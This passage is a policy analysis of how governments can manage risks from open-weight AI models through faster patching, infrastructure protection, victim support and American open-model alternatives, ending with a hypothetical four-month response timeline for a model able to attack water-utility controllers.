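A software repair is useful even if only some organisations install it, because each one that does protects itself. If 10,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw, and 20 per cent of those still exposed install the repair each week, about 4,100 (10,000 × 0.8⁴) are still exposed after four weeks. If 40 per cent install it each week, about 1,300 (10,000 × 0.6⁴) are still exposed after four weeks. At the slower rate, it would take about nine weeks to get that low.

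In this example, fixing flaws faster therefore achieves as much as delaying an open model by five weeks, and it does not require a foreign developer's consent. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview have also made defenders much better at finding flaws, but users are not protected until the software's maker writes a fix and customers install it.

#### Protecting critical infrastructure

Some water and power companies use old equipment whose makers no longer supply repairs. These utilities can disconnect it from the internet, limit who can log in, or practise running it by hand. This takes money and staff, which small utilities often lack. The House committees' recommendations devote more pages to sharing threat information and strengthening defences than to any of the other four headings, including building an American alternative to Chinese models.

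The attacker in the South Korean breaches avoided the banks' core networks, so a government that helped only the largest operators, and only with their main systems, would leave similar openings.

#### Helping victims

Support for victims is most advanced for fake intimate images, the harm from open models that NTIA could document best. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request since May 19, 2026. The FTC enforces the rule, which covers both real and AI-made images, including those from small generators that a restriction on large models would miss. But victims first have to find the images, and people may have copied them many times within 48 hours.

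#### Where these defences fall short

Downstream measures are usually a better first choice than controls on weights, mainly where the harm depends on a supplier, manufacturer or platform that the government can influence. The case for them is weakest for biological weapons, because universal screening could take years to achieve and one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. Keeping a dangerous biological model private might provide some of that time.

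The companies that opposed restrictions in July also argued for better defences. Their joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that defenders need capable models too. This argument is good for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, but much weaker for biology, where a defender with a better model still cannot make a supplier check the orders it receives.

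### Why an American substitute lowers the cost

A restriction is less disruptive if the people who lose a model can easily switch to another. The House committees found no competitive American open model, so many users could not easily switch now. Closed American models are an incomplete substitute, and not just because of their price. According to Uren, Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility", while it could fully adapt an open one.

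Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for access to a Chinese model, and the only American alternative costs 30 times as much. A ban on the Chinese model would cost the company an extra $290,000 a month. If an American open model were available at twice the Chinese price, the extra cost would be $10,000 a month. The company would also object less, which would make the ban easier to enforce.

Timing also matters, because a substitute is most useful if it arrives before businesses have built their products around a Chinese model. The committees gave the example of DJI, a Chinese company whose cheap drones became common among American police forces, farmers and power-line inspectors. By the time the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025, many organisations relied on DJI's drones.

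In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). The national programme that the House committees have proposed for American open models would go further. Uren supports this approach, arguing that American companies will keep turning to China if the government only obstructs Chinese models.

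NTIA had already suggested subsidies for open models in 2024, along with shared computing power for researchers. There has been some progress since. Reflection AI, an American start-up, says in *Make intelligence open and accessible to all* that it supplies open models to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department science programme, for use in the 17 national laboratories. Those models might replace Chinese ones in government research, but this does not show that Airbnb or a small software company would switch.

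A commercial substitute could need support for years. According to the committees, leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses and rely on state investment and subsidised computing power. An American programme that paid only for training might produce a good model that is too expensive to use or falls behind within a few months.

The industry would welcome the help. It has also regained its most prominent advocate of open models. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned in November. Officials should consider Nvidia's chip sales when judging its advice on costs.

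A substitute helps much less if the government restricts a model because of the model's capability. It still makes a restriction easier to justify, because people lose fewer benefits.

But if the substitute is also open and has the same dangerous skill, attackers can use it instead. The restriction then prevents no harm, so it is not justified, however small its burden. An American programme can therefore reduce dependence on China, but it will not make dangerous skills harder to obtain unless its developers test their own models and leave those skills out.

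### A hypothetical case with four months' warning

Suppose that on January 1, 2027, an American company offers a closed model that can break into the controllers for pumps and valves at water utilities. Officials expect a Chinese open model to match it on May 1. Testing takes three weeks, and choosing a response takes another five. The controller makers need four weeks to write patches, and the utilities need eight weeks to install them.

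If each step starts only after the one before it ends, the work takes 20 weeks and ends on May 21, almost three weeks after the open model appears. But the makers do not need to wait for the government's decision. If CAISI tells them about the flaws as soon as it finishes testing, the utilities can finish on April 16.

| Deadline | What must be done |
|---|---|
| Before January 1 | Set a threshold, name the official who decides, and list contacts at the manufacturers and utilities |
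| January 22 | CAISI confirms the skill, checks that existing open models lack it, and tells the manufacturers about the flaws |
| February 19 | The manufacturers finish the repairs |
| February 26 | The responsible official decides whether to do more, such as asking Beijing for a delay or restricting American releases |
| April 16 | The utilities have installed the repairs or disconnected equipment that nobody can repair |
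| May 1 | The open model is likely to have the skill |

This leaves about two weeks to spare. If the developer had let the government test the model 30 days before release, under Trump's June order, officials would have about four more weeks. If the open model instead arrived a month early, on April 1, some utilities would still be unprotected.

American chip restrictions might delay the open model, but officials should treat any such delay as a bonus and keep to the original dates.

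The decision is the step most likely to be late. CAISI has shown it can test a model within weeks, but the government has not published a threshold for open models or named an official to apply one. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days just to produce recommendations. A review of that length starting on January 1 would end on May 1, the day the open model is due.

The government can decide faster in an emergency. In June 2026, Lutnick restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, but the order had a weak legal basis and he lifted it within three weeks. An agreed threshold would make a quick decision easier to defend.

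Installing the repairs is the step next most likely to run late, since a small utility may have nobody whose job it is. Officials could start now by finding out which utilities need help. Before a real case arises, they could also give the people involved an invented test result and time how long they take to decide.
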